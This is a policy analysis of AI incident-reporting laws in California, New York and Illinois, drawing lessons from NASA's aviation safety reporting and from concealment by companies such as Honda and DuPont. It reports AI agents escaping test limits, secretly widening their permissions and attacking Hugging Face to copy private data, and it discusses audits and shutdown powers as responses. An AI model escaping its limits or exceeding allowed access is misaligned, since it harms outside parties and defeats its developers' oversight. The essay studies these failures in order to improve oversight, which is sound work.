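The violations that companies report may also be the least important ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations reported under EPA's policy with those the agency found itself. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, often a failure to file or keep records. A company can build a reputation for honesty by reporting minor violations while concealing something worse. This is a reason not to treat an AI developer's many reports of small problems as proof that it would report a serious one.

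### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best record of getting people to report events that would otherwise have stayed unknown. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

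The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 to share such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 it handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes an unsafe event to NASA.
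2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for more detail.
3. They remove names and other identifying information, and return a dated receipt to the person who reported.
4. NASA warns airlines, airports or the FAA about urgent hazards and adds selected reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA later finds out about the event from another source, the person can present the receipt. The agency may still record a violation but does not impose a fine or suspend a licence.

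That protection applies only if the person reports within ten days, did not break the rules deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes. It is therefore most useful for honest mistakes that ended safely, which are the near misses that the AI laws leave out.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one. It doesn't verify most of them, and the system doesn't raise the penalty for lying. Readers still have reason to believe the reports, because a pilot gains nothing by inventing an embarrassing mistake and gets protection from punishment by reporting a real one.

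But the reports can't show how common a hazard is. People choose whether to write to NASA, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report. Aviation can tolerate this weakness because radar, flight recorders and other crews also provide evidence of what happened, and the National Transportation Safety Board independently investigates crashes. A pilot who makes a serious mistake knows that someone else may reveal it, which makes the protection that comes with reporting more valuable.

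NASA's reporting system also protects individuals, not manufacturers. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about 737 MAX software that later played a part in two crashes, which killed 346 people. Aviation therefore had both candid reports from individuals and a serious deception by a company seeking approval for a profitable product. An AI developer filing a transparency report is in a position closer to Boeing's, while an engineer who notices that an agent has escaped from a test is closer to a pilot writing to NASA.

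### Concealment that nobody discovers

Honda, Cruise and DuPont are examples here because their omissions were discovered. Such cases make companies look less honest than they are on average, because complete reports that pass an audit rarely make the news. But the cases also leave out every company that successfully hid something, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

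Better data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The audit of Honda's past records could count the claims that Honda had never reported. The device studies cover millions of reports but can detect only late or miscategorized ones. The Gujarat researchers came closest to a true rate of false reporting because they measured pollution at plants whether or not anyone suspected them.

Long delays in discovering omissions also suggest that others may remain hidden. Honda's omissions lasted 11 years and DuPont's almost 20, and DuPont's data might never have reached EPA if a lawyer had not sued over drinking water. Cruise's omission became public within weeks because other people had seen the crash or its effects. Events without victims or witnesses probably stay hidden longest.

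### How far the comparison applies to AI

Like these companies, AI developers report on products they want to sell. But three differences make concealment by AI developers harder to discover.

NHTSA noticed that Honda reported fewer deaths and injuries than similar companies did. California would find such comparisons harder because there are only five to eight large frontier developers, and their models and internal testing differ widely. If one developer reported unusually few incidents, the state could not easily tell whether it was underreporting or unusually safe.

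Officials also have few past AI incidents to study. The device researchers could find suspicious delays because they had millions of dated reports. A frontier developer may file no incident reports for years, which would leave officials with nothing to check for similar patterns.

Injured drivers, patients and people who live near polluters can complain, sue or keep their own documents. The attack on Hugging Face also had outside victims. But when an agent secretly widens its permissions inside a developer's network, there are no such victims, and the evidence may never leave the company.

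Some features of AI make developers' reports easier to check. An outside evaluator can retest the same version of a model, much as the technicians in Gujarat remeasured the same chimneys, whereas nobody can repeat a car crash. Developers' logs can also record an agent's actions in more detail than a hospital's account of a faulty pump, but they only help with checking if the developer keeps them and someone else is allowed to read them.

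The small number of AI developers would also make regular checks practical. NHTSA's early-warning division had four employees to handle reports from the whole car industry, and the FDA receives more than a million device reports a year. A regulator with a few qualified specialists could check some claims from every large AI developer each year, without first guessing which one was hiding something.

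Quick detection matters more for AI, however. EPA could still act on DuPont's data after 20 years because PFOA was still in people's blood and water. A developer may replace a model within months, so an audit that exposes a false report two years later could help punish the company but would probably be too late to warn anyone about that model.

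## What would the proposed changes to these laws add?

Independent tests could catch a false report while the model is still in use, and California Governor Gavin Newsom now wants to require them at every stage of a model's development. OpenAI has asked California to expand the law that did not require the company to report the attack on Hugging Face. Ten days before that attack became public, Illinois enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits.

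| Weakness | New or proposed rule | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves out most escapes | OpenAI's amendments to SB 53; wider incident reporting in Newsom's plan | Proposed |
| Developers may not notice an escape | OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training and testing | Proposed |
| Nobody checks the reports | Yearly audits in Illinois | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
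| Nobody checks the reports | Independent testing in Newsom's plan | Proposed |
| Qualified auditors are scarce | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed |
| Each developer sets its own thresholds | State standards in Newsom's plan | Proposed |
| State officials cannot stop a dangerous model | Emergency shutdown orders in Newsom's plan | Proposed |
| State and federal rules may conflict | A national standard | Congress has not enacted one |

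### A wider duty to report

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger version, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It uses "serious incident" to mean conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

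That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents copied private data. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover a failed attempt, such as the one researchers alleged was made against RubyGems. But it would probably not cover an agent that got past only OpenAI's own controls and reached the internet, as some did in late May. Only a report of that kind of escape could have reached officials well before the Hugging Face attack.

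OpenAI's request also emphasizes monitoring more than reporting, so lawmakers would have to decide which findings a developer must send to Cal OES. Monitoring would still help, because OpenAI's security leaders did not know what its agents were doing, and no reporting duty can solve that problem alone.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required audits and a shutdown mechanism and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he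 takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

A wider reporting duty could change what can be inferred when a developer reports nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a 30% chance each year of an agent escaping its limits, and that developers never report escapes that did not happen.

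| Invented rules | Escapes the law covers | Escapes the developer notices | Share of noticed, covered escapes it reports | Chance that there was an escape, after a year of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 2% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Narrow definition, with monitoring and audits | 2% | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| Wide definition | 100% | 50% | 70% | 22% |
| Wide definition, with monitoring | 100% | 90% | 70% | 14% |
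| Wide definition, with monitoring and audits | 100% | 90% | 95% | 6% |

With only a wide definition, 300 of 1,000 developers have an escape and 105 of them report it. The other 195 report nothing, and neither do the 700 that had no escape, so 195 of the 895 developers that report nothing (22%) are hiding or overlooking an escape.

Monitoring and audits add almost nothing under the present narrow definition of a reportable incident, because a developer can pass every check without reporting an escape that the definition excludes. Widening the definition is therefore the first step towards making an absence of reports better evidence that nothing has gone wrong. It would do little to make reports more useful as warnings, because more of them would cover minor events and the average report would indicate less danger than one does now.

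### Audits in Illinois

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill had passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

Most of the Illinois law copies the other two states' laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its reporting deadlines and fines match New York's, and developers must report incidents to Illinois's emergency management agency. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

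Its main additions are these:

- An independent third party audits each large developer's compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.
- Auditors must be competent and pass a screening for conflicts of interest, and the law has rules for publishing their reports.
- Employees whom the law protects can use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.
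- Companies renew their ownership statements every year, compared with every two years in New York.

Davis Wright Tremaine also counts an anonymous internal channel for employees as an advance on California. But California already requires a similar one.

A compliance audit could reveal that a company skipped a test its framework required or failed to report an incident it should have. Audits would therefore give readers more reason to believe a company that reports no problems, but only on matters the law already covers. Auditors would mainly check whether the company kept its commitments, so a developer with a lenient threshold for danger could pass every year. Audits would do less for the credibility of warnings, which readers already have more reason to believe, though an auditor might catch an exaggerated one.

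An audit's reliability depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial reported far more truthfully under a system in which the plants no longer chose or paid them. A conflict-of-interest check can exclude an auditor that owns shares in a developer, but it is less likely to deal with one that wants the developer to hire it again next year.

A yearly audit may come too late to warn anyone, so it would mostly work by deterrence. A company that expects an auditor to read its logs has more reason to report honestly at the time.

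### California's plan for independent testing

When California dropped audits from SB 53, one argument for delaying them was the shortage of qualified auditors. The state has since passed two laws that may ease that shortage. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes both as ways to organise outside assessment but mentions no duty on developers to use it. The laws can make a company's statements more credible only if the company uses outside assessment.

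Newsom's recommendations would create that duty. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and the state would set baseline standards for all companies. State standards would help with the problem of companies moving their own thresholds. For example, Halden, the invented company that raised its limit for hacking ability after its model Tern had crossed it, could not raise a limit set by the state.

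Common standards would make warnings easier to interpret, because models that crossed a risk threshold at different companies would be comparable. Independent testing would help most when a developer says nothing about a danger or says there is none, because someone outside the company would have looked for it. It would help less with past incidents, which a tester cannot confirm without the developer's logs.

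Several groups that work on AI safety support the plan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "sharp and tightly focused on the most important things". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers. These statements come from the governor's press release *What they are saying* (2026), which collects comments from supporters and so doesn't show how developers or other critics will respond.

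Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis a week earlier in their guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They say the "trust but verify" approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53 gives Cal OES no special power to obtain the evidence, so verification still needs legislation. Some contributors to the guide have since joined organisations it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the original California Report, now works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is at OpenAI. Another contributor has moved to Cal OES, which may give the agency some of the expertise it needs.

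Some developers already allow outside checks without being legally required to. METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's records for six days after the Hugging Face attack. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors further access but kept some power to redact or delay what the assessors publish. Such access can make a warning more credible when an assessor confirms it. It helps less when no warning appears, because readers cannot tell whether the assessors found nothing, never saw the relevant evidence or are waiting to publish. A company can also narrow voluntary access when the findings become awkward, which a legal right of access would prevent.

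### The power to shut a model down

Under Newsom's plan, companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Cal OES could not have stopped OpenAI's tests in May even if it had received a clear report and understood it. The power to order a shutdown would let the state act on such a report.

The shutdown power could also make developers less willing to report dangers. In the earlier example, Halden stood to lose $5 million by reporting a danger and $200 million in business if someone exposed its silence, so reporting was more profitable once the chance of exposure passed 2.5%. If a report might also lead to a shutdown, and that risk added $50 million to the expected cost of reporting, the chance of exposure would have to pass 27.5%. Warnings would become rarer but more believable, since no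 company would risk a shutdown to advertise its model. Silence would become weaker evidence that a model is safe, unless independent testers or auditors also raised the chance of exposure. Newsom's plan includes such testing, but lawmakers who adopted the shutdown power without it could make reporting worse.

The plan would also let the state limit AI systems that design their own successors without human input. Bullock described this as a ban, but AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the underlying report as not recommending an immediate cap. The state would use this power only once automated research posed a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign wants a cap now because it fears the danger will become clear too late. A cap would not by itself make developers' statements more credible, but a state that waits for evidence of danger would depend heavily on what developers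 disclose about their own research.

### State rules and federal rules

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have regulated AI themselves. President Donald Trump warned them not to in late 2025, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws may face challenges under Trump's Executive Order 14365 or the White House's national policy framework for AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the larger threats to these laws are a successful lawsuit and an act of Congress that overrides them. Until courts or Congress decide whether the laws stand, developers may take the risk of a state fine less seriously, which would weaken the deterrent against false reports.

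Opponents of state regulation object to states setting AI policy as well as to the policies themselves. In testimony for a hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that one or two large states should not make policy for the whole nation. Courts read the US Constitution as preventing states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued that proposals in California and New York risked doing so, with burdens far greater than any local benefit. The paper appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

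Most of those 1,000 bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the three frontier laws have become more alike since the two pieces were published. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". The laws' similarity partly addresses the complaint about cost, because a company can prepare one set of documents for all three states. It also partly confirms Thierer's point about power, because a developer that must pass an audit in Illinois will probably prepare for it everywhere, whatever voters in other states prefer.

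All three state laws also let developers meet some duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Congress could still remove the state's audit requirement by overriding the Illinois law entirely.

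The effect of a federal law therefore depends on its contents and on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum for state rules. ARI, which opposes using SB 53 as the national standard, quotes Newsom himself as saying that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, developers' warnings and silence would be about as credible as they are in California now, and their silence would be less credible than under Illinois's audits. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt his new framework or at least treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

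*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a smaller change that would not need a new law. States would exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then notice if a developer told two states different things about the same model. That would make developers' warnings and reassurances slightly more credible, but it would not reveal a fact that a developer left out of every report.

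### The case for narrow duties

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed technical rules can. This is a good argument against fixing particular tests in a statute, and to some extent against the baseline standards that Newsom wants the state to set. It is a weaker argument against audits, because an Illinois auditor can check whatever methods a company currently promises to use.

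The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* agrees that disclosure leaves room to experiment, but warns that even SB 53 may produce too much paperwork. Large developers may file a summary of internal risks every quarter even when nothing has changed, which could make important information harder to find. The R Street Institute, which included New York's RAISE Act in a list of ten bad AI measures, also objects to "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements.

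A wider incident definition would produce more reports. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If each of five to eight large developers reported 80 events a year, Cal OES would receive 400 to 640 reports, or about 8 to 12 a week. A small team could read that many, although it could not investigate them all. Lawmakers could ask for prompt reports when a model escapes and reaches outside systems, and a short quarterly list of other incidents, so that regulators would notice urgent cases and still know the total.

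Conflicts between state rules have become less of a problem since the Reason Foundation raised the issue. Its example was an early version of New York's act, which also used training cost to determine which models it covered. New York has since adopted California's thresholds. The deadlines still differ, but a company can meet all of them by following the shortest.

Protecting trade secrets is a more lasting problem, because auditors and state testers need to see evidence that companies guard closely. Each new reader adds to the risk of a leak, and leaked details of a model's safeguards could help an attacker. An auditor can reduce this risk by examining the evidence on the company's premises and publishing only its conclusions. The public would then have to trust the auditor, which is another reason for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor.

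OpenAI said that protecting its training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, said that OpenAI may be able to absorb such costs while its competitors cannot. If he is right, OpenAI's request to California for more regulation could help preserve its lead.

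The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI opposed the law before it had paid for the new safeguards and asked for a stronger one afterwards, with a definition that closely fits an attack it had already disclosed. But a rule can suit OpenAI and still be useful, and lawmakers could limit the harm to competition by requiring costly monitoring only from companies above the $500 million revenue threshold and having smaller ones report the escapes they find. That would still burden a developer with $600 million in revenue much more than OpenAI. Reporting costs far less than security, so the worry about rivals is a better argument against OpenAI's proposed security rules than against a wider duty to report.

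Supporters of stronger rules reply that narrow duties also harm outsiders such as Hugging Face. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on untested legal arguments and that waiting until after the damage is "a losing strategy". She wants testing rules, mandatory incident reporting and outside audits. The Reason Foundation had itself predicted that lawmakers might turn to stricter measures if reporting became a formality. They have begun to do so for a different reason, after an attack that the state did not require OpenAI to report.
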